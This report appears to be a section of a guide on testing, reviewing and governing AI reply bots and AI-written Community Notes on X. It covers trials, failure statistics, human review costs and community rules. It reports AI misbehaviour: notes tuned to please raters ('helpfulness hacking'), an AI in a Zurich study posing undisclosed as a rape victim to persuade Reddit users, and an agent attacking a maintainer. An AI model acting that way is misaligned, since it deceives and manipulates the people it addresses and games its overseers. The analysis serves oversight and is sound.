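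The best of the five bots used GPT-4 and a prompt based on Socratic questioning, which asks people to examine their own beliefs. It was significantly more specific and fair than all the others, but it was not significantly better than every other bot at making people cooperative or respectful. The bot is now outdated, but the problems with measuring these abilities remain.

Other people who read the finished conversations rated the GPT-4 bots significantly lower on cooperation and respect than the players had. GPT-4 also judged the bots. Its scores had a correlation of between 0.37 and 0.60 with people's, where 1 would be perfect, but it overrated the weakest bots and was unreliable at ranking similar ones.

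The players' own ratings are not much stronger evidence. A player who reports becoming more respectful is saying how they intend their character to behave, with no reputation at stake and no real opponent. Players who liked their character also tended to report more change. The characters had no later posts to check, whereas the field experiments on X and Reddit measured what users posted the following week.

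### Comparison with human facilitators

An operator can also give the same threads to experienced people and compare their decisions with the bot's. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) compares experts and models on whether to step in at all. Ten experts and six open models read six-comment excerpts from sources that included Wikipedia disputes, Reddit and radio debates, and rated whether a facilitator should encourage someone, discourage someone, or do nothing. The experts flagged malformed excerpts, which left 721.

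Most of the experts chose to do nothing in a large majority of cases. The models intervened much more often, particularly to offer encouragement. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the choice most models made. The clearest examples were calm exchanges in which people told stories about their lives. In the town's group, such a model might thank every member who shared a memory of the café. Each reply would be harmless, but together they could crowd out conversation between neighbours, as simpler bots seem to have done on Reddit.

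The researchers then tested whether models could predict where the facilitators in the original discussions had intervened. Some models predicted an intervention almost everywhere and others almost nowhere. Small classifiers trained for the task were more consistent, but only 32% to 42% of the interventions they predicted had taken place. An operator could raise the classifier's threshold to make a bot more cautious, but it would then miss more threads that need help.

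Li and colleagues compared the wording of mediation messages written by models and by people. The models' messages were longer and much harder to read, and they contained fewer questions. The human messages came from an earlier collection, so the people and the models were not answering the same threads. None of the 11 measures recorded whether a quarrel ended.

This kind of test uses human decisions as the standard, but those decisions are not always good. In the collection that Alali and colleagues used, experts gave half of the human-written replies the lowest mark for whether someone could post them without editing. Facilitators also disagree with each other. A bot that departs from one person's choice may be right, though it is probably wrong if all ten experts made that same choice.

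### Small randomised trials

Only a trial that randomly leaves some threads unanswered shows how real people respond to a reply. The trial must randomise whole threads, not individual replies, because people in the same thread influence one another. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) randomised whole discussion groups. Its second study also varied the bot's name, from "Alex" to "Alex (AI Moderator)", so a trial can also test how the bot is labelled.

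A trial needs to measure behaviour as well as opinion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money among charities. Participants preferred having a model as facilitator, mainly because it made the discussion feel inclusive. Yet facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, and participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted the share of money that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. An operator who relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed this influence and approved the bot.

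*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a trial of GPT-4o and human facilitators with 1,475 people in 281 groups. The GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitators significantly changed the final decision. Without the human comparison, the lack of an effect on decisions might have looked like a weakness of the model.

A system can also do less well with people than with a model judge. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) developed a facilitator using a model judge that they had first adjusted to match human annotators (kappa 0.70). The judge preferred this facilitator to ones with expert-written prompts in 61.4% of 736 decisions, counting ties as half. In 462 live conversations, participants reported less friction than earlier participants had with the expert prompts, but their raw ratings of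 the facilitator itself were weaker.

The judge had looked at one moment at a time, and nearly half of the new facilitator's wins came from rules about holding back. A facilitator that stays silent whenever silence is the best choice can still seem to do little overall. But the live comparison was not randomised. The later participants began with lower expectations of an AI facilitator, and the differences in ratings were no longer significant after adjusting for those expectations.

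Trials of this kind need many threads. Suppose 20% of flagged threads normally turn hostile, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15% at the usual 5% threshold. The number of threads needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900.

Detecting a rise to 25% takes about 1,100 threads in each group. A large platform can collect that many in a day, but the town's group can't. If a trial with 50 threads in each group finds no significant difference, the bot could still be making things considerably worse.

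### What 3,000 clean replies prove

Even a large test can miss a rare failure. If a bot fails in a share p of its replies, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 test replies without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For a bot that posts 100,000 replies a day, that would mean up to 100 bad ones. To lower this limit to one a day, the operator would need 300,000 test replies without a failure.

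This assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If a model judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 200 bad replies a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts. For each test prompt, including those the model usually answers well, the researchers estimate how often it would fail if it answered many times. They then measure how the highest of these failure rates rise as the test set grows, and extend the trend. With 1,000 prompts, they can forecast the highest failure rate among 100,000, although the forecasts can be sensitive to which prompts are tested.

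The rule of three also applies only if the test posts are a random sample of the posts the bot will reply to. Suppose a bot replies in 100,000 threads a day, 1% of them contain hateful posts, and the bot repeats the hatred in a third of those. It would post about 333 bad replies a day. A test on 3,000 calm threads would find none of these failures. A random sample of 3,000 live threads would include about 30 with hateful posts and reveal about ten failures.

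The easiest way to get such a sample is to run the finished system on live posts for a week or two without publishing its drafts. This also tests the trigger, the search and the handling of pictures, which matters because Grok did worse on X than through its API. The operator should draw the sample from many threads, because 3,000 replies from a few busy threads are much weaker evidence than 3,000 from separate ones. Many replies can be about the same thing, as when Grok answered questions about one fake airport video 312 times.

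### A plan that keeps the three failures apart

A change that reduces one kind of failure can increase another. Suppose a new version of a bot cuts false claims from 10% of replies to 4%, but raises undeserved rebukes from 3% to 6%. The average falls from 6.5% to 5%, so an operator who looked only at the average would launch a bot that wrongly rebukes people twice as often. The plan therefore needs a separate measure and limit for each kind of failure, and the operator should set the limits before seeing results.

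| Failure | Tests before the bot posts | Measures in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | People check the facts in a random sample of private drafts; software counts claims to be a person | Error rate in a random sample of replies, and separately in the most-read ones |
| Unequal treatment | Paired posts go through the trigger as well as the model, in neutral and hostile threads | Who gets replies and undeserved rebukes, by dialect and other cues |
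| Escalation | Experts mark threads where the bot should stay silent; simulated quarrels expose obvious faults | Hostility in threads with and without the bot, and in the same people's later posts |

The operator can start with the fixed test set and a model judge, which will eliminate the worst versions with little effort. People should grade a few hundred of the same drafts, including some that the judge passed, to measure how much the judge misses. Next comes the private run on live posts. The operator should keep the results for deliberately difficult cases, such as threads full of abuse, separate so that they don't distort the estimate for ordinary ones.

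A version that stays within all three limits can go on to a randomised trial, in which a person approves each reply. Earlier tests can't rule out that the bot will escalate quarrels, because no real person has replied to it yet. The trial should stop early if any of the three measures exceeds its limit, even if the other two have improved.

Any change to the model, system prompt, search or trigger requires running the fixed test set again, even a change as small as the one that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts.

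## Checking and approving replies before they appear

A bot that passes its tests will still write some bad replies once it goes live, so the operator can also check each draft before posting it. Software can compare the draft with its sources, have a second model review it, or drop it when the risk of an error is too high. These checks usually take seconds or minutes. A person can also approve the draft, but this takes longer and costs much more.

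### Matching claims to sources

In source matching, software splits a draft into separate claims and looks for a passage in the retrieved pages that supports each one. The draft "The café failed its inspection on 3 March, so the county closed it" contains three claims: the failure, the date and the closure. If the county's record shows that the café passed on 3 March, it supports the date, contradicts the failure and doesn't mention a closure. The software can then have the model write a new draft, or post nothing. If the software compared the whole sentence with the record at once, it might accept the draft because the café and the date match.

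The simplest check only tests whether links work. It stops invented addresses, but a page that loads may not support the claim. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe a stricter check in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They built the Community Writer, a program that drafts notes for X. For posts with pictures or video, one of its reviewing models compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of every page the note cites. If the note claims that a video is old, a cited page must show exactly the same video. A check like this could have stopped Grok from accepting the fake airport video as real on the basis of true reports about a different attack.

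The reviewing model looks at each note once. If it rejects the note, the software asks three more times, and the note survives only if all three answers are favourable. Suppose the model approves a good note 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, with independent errors. The chances of passing are then

good note: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.90

bad note: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.21.

The extra questions halve the number of good notes lost and let through almost no additional bad ones. But asking again doesn't help if the model misreads a picture the same way every time.

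Source matching also can't tell whether the source is right, as Reddit's kratom advice showed.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model reads the post, the draft and the sources, and answers questions about the draft. Narrow questions seem to work best, so an operator will probably learn more from "Does this draft accuse a named person of anything?" than from "Is this a good reply?" The models that graded the general quality of counterspeech barely agreed with experts. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 sort people's suggestions by intent and by type of evidence, and its agreement with human annotators (kappa) was between 0.78 and 0.91. Agreement fell to between 0.61 and 0.64 when GPT-5.5 rated how actionable a suggestion was, which is a vaguer question. GPT-5.5 is also a stronger model than those that graded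 counterspeech, which must account for some of the difference between the two sets of results.

*Dialectical Alignment* (2024) cites research in which advanced AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also lists such judges' tendency to favour their own output as a known concern, which is a reason to use different models for writing and reviewing. The Community Writer uses versions of Grok for both, so its writers and reviewers may overlook the same problems.

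Tone is harder to review than facts, but examples can help. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), five people rated 36 items for harm, negative emotion and other qualities, and explained their ratings. The judge then received relevant examples with all five opinions, including the disagreements. Its harm ratings agreed strongly with the human average on items held back for testing. The moderators of a town's group could build a similar collection from their own threads. From it, the judge would learn what they find harmful, though not how an angry member will respond.

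The Community Writer's reviewers are strict. The table shows how posts moved through the Community Writer's largest feed over four weeks in June 2026. A post can enter this feed after a single user tags Grok to ask whether it is true.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed a filter that predicts whether a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| Received a draft | 76,787 |
| Had a draft that passed review | 8,981 |
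| Had a note that human raters found helpful | 946 |

The software discarded its drafts for 88% of the posts it wrote them for. Only about a tenth of the posts whose drafts passed review ended up with a note rated helpful, though many of the other notes received too few ratings. Miller and colleagues don't report how many good drafts the reviewers discarded.

### When to stay silent

A reply bot needs a rule for when an answer is too risky to post. The operator can score replies as in a test that penalises wrong answers, and choose the penalty c. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c and no reply scores 0. A reply with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)c on average, so the bot should post only when p > c/(1 + c).

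For a question about the café's opening hours, c might be 1, so the bot should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, c is 9 and the answer needs at least a 90% chance of being right. For an accusation against Mr Haddad, a c of 99 would raise the threshold to 99%.

The threshold should also be higher when a neighbour is likely to answer anyway, because the bot's answer then adds less. If a right answer is worth only 0.5, the condition becomes p > c/(0.5 + c), so the threshold is about 95% when c is 9.

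The rule is only useful if the operator can estimate p. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, but current models don't reliably meet that standard. On Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right and about 12% wrong, so it is right on 79/91, or 87%, of the questions it attempts. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, its answers to 100 questions would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than the 0 it would score by staying silent.

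The comparison is slightly unfair because the benchmark deducts only one point for a wrong answer. But the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested guessed too often even when the question stated a 9-point penalty for a wrong answer, and Moon's smaller models hardly reacted to a higher threshold. Agreement between two drafts is a better signal. It raised the share of Gemini 3 Pro's answers that were right from about 72% to 87%, which is still short of 90%.

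An operator can instead measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence it reports. People check 1,000 old drafts, and the operator groups them by reported confidence. If the model was right on 82% of the drafts it rated at 90% and on 93% of those it rated at 98%, an operator who wants 90% accuracy should set the software to require a rating of 98%. The operator has to repeat the check after changing the model or moving the bot to a community with different questions.

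A correct reply can also be unwelcome. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer for Community Notes that wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for another 6.9% because it lacked evidence. Raters who criticised its notes still called them unnecessary more often than they did human notes on the same posts (36.6% against 25.7%). The AI writer had often taken a joke or an opinion literally. A bot therefore needs to estimate both whether a reply is true and whether anyone wants it.

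### What human approval costs

Suppose a bot drafts 10,000 replies a day and 2% of them, or 200, are bad. If reviewers catch 80% of those, 40 still get through. Checking every draft for 30 seconds takes about 83 hours a day, full-time work for more than ten people. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* values volunteer raters' time at $15 an hour. At that rate, the reviewers would cost about $1,250 a day, or nearly $8 for each bad reply they stop.

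A reviewer can notice an insult in thirty seconds but needs longer to look up an inspection record. R Street assumes that rating a note takes a minute and a half, and at that pace reviewing all 10,000 drafts would take 250 hours. Reviewers will also reject some good drafts. If they reject 3% of the 9,800 good ones, they lose 294, which is more than the number of bad ones they catch.

The 80% is an assumption, and there are reasons to expect less. bidt warns that people may quickly accept a model's suggestions without thinking critically or feeling that the words are their own. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) offers more direct evidence from Community Notes. Its automated checks disagreed with human raters over the relevance of 11.7% of notes rated helpful and the correctness of 14.0%. For notes rated unhelpful, the disagreement was 5.5%. The researchers examined 89 notes that their system classified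 as relevant but incorrect, and concluded that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. The system could be wrong about some of these notes, but the pattern suggests that people wrongly approve notes more often than they wrongly reject them. Operators should worry most about wrongful approvals, because models write fluently whether or not they are right.

Reviewers of a reply bot may do worse than these raters, because 49 of every 50 drafts they read are fine. An operator can measure how many errors they catch by secretly mixing in drafts with known errors. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The system must block the planted drafts from being posted, even if a reviewer approves them.

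Reviewing only risky drafts saves most of the review time. In the table, we assume that software picks out the riskiest 10% of drafts and that these include 70% of the bad ones.

| Arrangement | Hours a day | Bad replies posted |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 |
| One reviewer reads every draft for 30 seconds and catches 80% | 83 | 40 |
| One reviewer reads the riskiest 10% for 30 seconds and catches 80% | 8 | 88 |
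| One reviewer reads the riskiest 10% for two minutes and catches 95% | 33 | 67 |
| Two reviewers each read every draft for 30 seconds and make independent errors | 167 | 8 |

Reviewing only the 1,000 drafts that the software flags as risky stops more than half of the bad replies and takes a tenth of the work of reviewing every draft. Reading those drafts more carefully helps, but the 60 bad drafts that the software missed still go out. To match a full review, the software would have to find 80% of the bad drafts, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

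Which drafts people review therefore matters more than how carefully they read them. Selecting only drafts with low model confidence will miss confident errors, so the operator should add fixed categories, such as any draft that makes a claim about a named person, gives medical advice or answers a hostile post. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the remaining drafts to find out what the software misses. In this example, only one in 150 of those drafts is bad, so a useful estimate of the error rate would require a sample of several thousand.

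### How Community Notes chooses what to display

Community Notes is the fullest working example of people approving text that models write. A note is a correction attached to a post rather than a reply in the thread, but it also publicly answers someone's claim. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed the current arrangement, in which people and models both write notes but only people rate them. The researchers, some of whom work on Community Notes, argue that readers' trust depends on who evaluates a note rather than who drafts it.

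X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Developers must first pass automatic tests that check 50 notes for working links, abuse and opinionated writing. Contributors then see the notes, labelled as AI-generated, and rate each one helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

X doesn't average these ratings. It fits a formula that predicts the rating r that user u gives note n:

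r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general level of ratings across all users and notes.
- iᵤ is how generous this user usually is.
- iₙ is how helpful the note is to people regardless of their viewpoint. This is the note's helpfulness score.
- fᵤ is the user's viewpoint and fₙ the note's. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The software infers the viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, and Li and Bakker report that these viewpoints correspond closely to left and right in politics.

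According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X displays a note only if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some other conditions are met. To illustrate the effect with made-up numbers, suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and fᵤ is −0.5 for raters on the left and 0.5 for raters on the right.

| Note | iₙ | fₙ | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Average if 90% of raters are on the right |
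|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Broadly helpful | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The one-sided note has the higher average rating, but only because more people from its own side rated it. X would display the other note. Requiring agreement across viewpoints stops the larger or more active side from approving whatever it likes, and makes it harder for either side to dismiss a note as the work of its opponents.

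The requirement doesn't prevent organised voting. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned a helpful rating in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about a day. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

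### A three-month trial of a model writer

Li and Bakker ran their automated note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and, if so, to draft it. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

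On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and so did raters on the left. On the right the advantage was only about 0.01. The researchers also fitted a formula for the advantage at each viewpoint f:

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The formula predicts that raters to the right of about f = 0.55 prefer the human notes. The model's notes were more popular overall, but the evidence that they appeal to both sides is weaker than the average suggests.

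X nevertheless displayed 13.07% of the model's notes and 18.02% of the human ones. A likely reason is that AI writers can see a post only after enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, against 22 for the model's. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored 0.21 and the human ones 0.18, a statistically significant but small difference. When the same person rated a model's note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings tied 71% of the time.

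R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones from September 2025 to March 2026. These figures seem to contradict the trial, but R Street compared notes on different posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, while people write about anything, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam. Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer to human writers on that point, and it suggests that a good model writes notes about as well as people do, or slightly better.

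None of these results measures accuracy. Raters more often said the model's notes had good sources and neutral language, but they were no less likely to call the notes incorrect.

### Too many notes and too few raters

Li, De and colleagues warned in 2025 that models could produce more notes than people can rate. AI accounts wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. By May, according to Indicator, eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of the notes visible on X.

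Most notes never get a verdict, partly because the formula pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero, as if about nine people had already rated it neither better nor worse than expected. Laprevotte shows that a note with k ratings scores its average rating, adjusted for the raters' generosity and viewpoints, multiplied by k/(k + 9). To reach 0.40, a note with ten ratings needs an adjusted average of 0.76, while a note with 100 needs only 0.44. This protects against a few friends approving each other's notes. But of 529,847 waiting notes that met the other main conditions, a third had a high enough average and lacked only ratings. Many will never get more, because raters move on within a day or so.

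X limits the number of notes with daily quotas. Each writer's quota depends on a score: its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes with enough ratings to count. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings are bad, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes that raters found helpful while using 22% of all ratings.

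Even so, unnecessary notes waste a lot of volunteers' time. R Street counted 277,282 ratings that marked an AI note as not needed. At a minute and a half each, those ratings add up to about 6,900 hours in seven months. An operator who relies on community members to approve drafts should limit how many they see, because members are harder to replace than drafts.

### Notes written to please raters

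A quota that rewards helpful ratings gives developers a reason to train models on those ratings, as the 2025 proposal recommends. Under the proposal, one model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the writing model learns to raise that predicted score. One of the Community Writer's two writing models was trained on what people found helpful in the past.

Li, De and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce "helpfulness hacking", in which models learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. Better models could make the problem worse, because they can assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Raters readily reward fluent writing, so the danger is real, though nobody has shown that it has happened on a large scale. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that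 study dates from 2024, before AI began writing notes. Someone should repeat it with a random sample of AI notes.

The proposal's remedy is to show raters arguments generated by two models, one criticizing a note's sources and logic and the other defending the note, and let the raters decide between them. This could expose a misused source that a hurried reader would miss. But the arguments would also take longer to read, which is a serious drawback when ratings are already scarce.

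DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six dominant writers, although Indicator described the writers in May as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. People still decide which notes appear, but they choose largely from drafts written by X.

### The price in time

Laprevotte puts the average delay between a post and the appearance of its note at 26 hours. Most of that delay probably comes after someone has written the note. In R Street's data, the average time from writing to a verdict was about 21 to 22 hours for both AI and human notes, counting only notes that got a verdict. A minority of very slow verdicts raises that average, and the median was about six hours. Six hours is acceptable for a correction that will stay on a post, but far too slow for a reply to someone who tagged a bot and expects an answer within minutes.

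Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its support is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already displayed and its opposition is no stronger than theirs, provided it would still qualify after one additional strongly negative rating. In a replay of X's public data on 857,256 notes, this rule would have displayed 35,945 that X did not. A sample of raters in the same data had found these about as helpful as the notes that only X displayed. But notes that both systems chose would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. Using ratings more efficiently doesn't remove the wait for people to submit them.

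Improving a draft can also delay it. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. De and colleagues found that the revisions made notes more helpful. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes earned a helpful rating, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. X treats each revision as a new note that needs its own ratings, and only 40.9% of those who rated the first version returned to rate the second. Similarly, if a reply bot's software edits a draft after approval, nobody has approved the text that appears.

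A town's discussion group couldn't gather ten ratings for every draft, but it could apply the same principle by requiring two moderators who often disagree to approve any reply about a named person. Because their views differ, they would also be less likely to both miss the same error, which is the assumption behind the last row of the review table.

### Leaving the decision to people

For replies to hate, bidt recommends dividing the work. A model could draft logical or calming arguments and patiently point out contradictions. People should provide empathy, show solidarity with those under attack, and uphold the community's norms. bidt also calls for transparent procedures and regular independent audits, and concludes that AI cannot replace human responsibility. In *Threat and Remedy*, Rieger and Haim (2026) likewise want models to supply facts and support while people keep the authenticity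 and agency that give counterspeech its value.

The bidt study reports a consensus among 18 experts and several practitioners, not an experiment, but its division fits the field results, in which appeals to empathy from a model did badly. The division also changes approval, because a neighbour who posts a draft under their own name has more reason to read it carefully than a reviewer working through a queue. Neighbours may still accept drafts uncritically, as the study warns, so the software could offer facts and a rough outline instead of a finished message that needs only a click.

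### Which failures a check can catch

| Check | False claims | Unequal treatment | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source matching | Catches claims that the sources contradict or don't support | Misses differences in warmth or tone | Misses it |
| Second model | Catches made-up personal experiences and some factual errors | Catches stereotypes, and differences if it sees a comparison draft | Catches insults and obvious misjudgments of tone |
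| Silence when unsure | Removes many likely errors | May leave some groups with fewer answers | Prevents it only where the bot stays silent |
| Human approval | Catches what reviewers know or look up | Catches stereotypes, but rarely differences between replies | Works best if the reviewer knows the people involved |
| Agreement across viewpoints | Catches errors that either side notices | Misses prejudices that both sides share | Blocks some partisan wording |

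Checks on drafts work best against false claims, because the evidence against a false claim often exists before anyone posts it. Unequal treatment rarely shows in a single draft. Software could run the paired test on live posts by drafting a second reply to the same post with the name or dialect changed, then having a reviewing model compare the two. This doubles the number of drafts, so an operator might test only a random sample of posts. Decisions not to reply need the same scrutiny. If a model's confidence scores are lower for posts written in African American English, a single threshold will leave more of those writers' questions unanswered.

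Escalation is the hardest problem to spot in a draft because it depends on how the reader reacts. Munger sent the same sentence from different accounts and got different results, so no reviewer could have predicted the effect from the words alone. A moderator may know that the man who insulted Mr Haddad has just lost his job, or that he and the café owner have been feuding for years. That knowledge helps the moderator decide whether to reply at all, which matters more than the wording.

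The operator can also monitor a reply after it appears. The Community Writer checks new ratings every 60 seconds and withdraws notes that are likely to fail. A reply bot could similarly withdraw its reply when people object and stop answering in that thread, though by then the person it answered may have read the reply and taken a screenshot.

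## Disclosure, community rules and law

A bot may be unwelcome in a community even if a person approves every reply. Researchers from the University of Zurich read each model-written comment before it appeared on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They didn't disclose that a model had written the comments, although the community's rules forbid undisclosed AI content.

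The researchers first told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told members on 26 April. The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) preserves the moderators' announcement, which quotes the researchers' message. The researchers wrote that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

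The model had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. It also received another model's guesses about each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's old posts. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment for harm, yet they approved the one in which the model posed as a rape victim. A reviewer looking for insults or dangerous advice could easily approve a moving personal story. Meta AI's story about a gifted child was also false, but Willison points out that it at least appeared under Meta AI's name.

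The moderators filed an ethics complaint. They asked for a public apology, for the results to stay unpublished, and for a rule that researchers get moderators' permission first. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. The university replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator and would coordinate with communities in future. But it called the risks "minimal" and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

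That position changed within days of the announcement. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, calls the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the university says the results will not be published. The university said the researchers had made that decision themselves, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms, but 13 were still active when the moderators listed them.

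An ethics committee can judge whether a study's risks are acceptable, but it can't waive a community's rules. Only the moderators could have given permission, and they wrote that they would have refused.

### What communities forbid

Communities have settled on quite different rules, partly because they are protecting different things.

| Community | Main rule | What it is meant to prevent | Enforcement |
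|---|---|---|---|
| r/changemyview | No undisclosed AI content or bots | Members arguing with software without knowing it | Moderators remove comments; Reddit bans accounts |
| Stack Overflow | No model-written answers | Fluent wrong answers, and answers people can get elsewhere | Deletion, warnings and suspensions |
| matplotlib | A person must understand and answer for each contribution; no posting through bots or agents | Volunteers spending time on code that nobody can explain | Closed requests, bans and reports to GitHub |
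| X | Automated accounts carry a label; AI reply bots need approval | Unmarked or unwanted replies | Limits on what software can post through the API |

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot came out. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues later tested ChatGPT on 517 of the site's questions and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers (*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, 2024). In a small user study, participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time. Readers vote for the best answers on the site, so an answer with errors they miss can still reach the top.

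Those results concern an early model, and today's models write much better code. But accuracy was never the only reason for the ban. According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, the site's help page also says that users expect answers written by people and can easily get an AI answer elsewhere. Someone who posts a question after their own assistant has failed gains little from another model's attempt.

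*Unraveling the Impact* found that the ban changed the answers people posted on Stack Overflow. It compared the site with Reddit before and after the ban, so that a trend affecting both sites would cancel out. The study looked at wording and votes, so it is better evidence of whether people complied with the ban than of whether their answers were accurate.

Enforcing the ban is harder. In 2023, the company behind Stack Overflow told moderators not to delete posts or suspend people on the basis of AI-detection software. One moderator replied that they had found detectors unreliable within about two weeks and had not been depending on them. Even a fairly good detector would lead to many false accusations. Suppose models write 100 of 1,000 answers, and the detector catches 90 of those but wrongly flags 5% of the 900 human ones. It would flag 135 answers, and 45 of them, a third, would be written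 by humans.

The ban now covers a site that receives few new questions. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) counts 969 in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022. The ban can't explain most of that fall, because people who ask an assistant no longer need the site, and the count had already dropped by almost half from its 2014 peak before ChatGPT appeared. The company has since opened a separate service for coding agents. *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (Tech Times, 2026) describes it as a database where agents look up solutions and add their own, with reputations linked to human logins. Other sites in the same network can set their own policies on AI content, according to the draft help text in *Proposed changes to Help Center articles to include mention of AI-generated content*.

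Software projects care more about who will answer for a contribution than about which tool wrote it. matplotlib relied on an accountability rule when it turned away the agent that then attacked Scott Shambaugh. NumPy's *AI Policy* similarly requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and be able to explain the code, and it bars them from generating those explanations automatically. The imaging library silx follows the same policy, and its *Policy on generative AI* also reserves easy tasks for people, since "the value of solving those is for a human to learn by doing".

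A reviewer can apply this kind of rule without a detector by asking the contributor to explain the code. This used to be a good test, but current models explain code well, so a good explanation no longer proves that the contributor understands it. The project can still use the rule to hold contributors responsible if they turn out to have lied.

Atlassian, a software company with a large user forum, takes a looser approach. Its June 2026 rules are aimed at people who frequently post AI answers across many threads without disclosing it. It asks members to report posts that mislead people or do harm, but not posts that just sound AI-written. This spares people who used a model to tidy up their English. The rules would not have stopped an AI account from posing as a rape victim unless a member had worked out that the story was false.

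X has the most direct means of enforcement, because it can refuse posts sent through its API. A bot that operates an ordinary account through a web browser avoids that control, so X has to detect it by its behaviour. Reddit faces the same problem and told Research Live that it had improved its automated detection after the Zurich experiment. Reddit also expects users to follow each community's rules, which gives moderators authority over bots that members bring in.

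Moderators have much less authority over a platform's own bots than over other people's. Facebook group administrators can switch Meta AI off, but moderators of medical communities on Reddit could not remove Reddit Answers from them. If a company lets volunteers ban other people's bots but not its own, it is asking them to take responsibility for a space they don't fully control.

### Who must disclose a bot in the European Union

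Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A July amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. That grace period has ended, so the whole article now applies.

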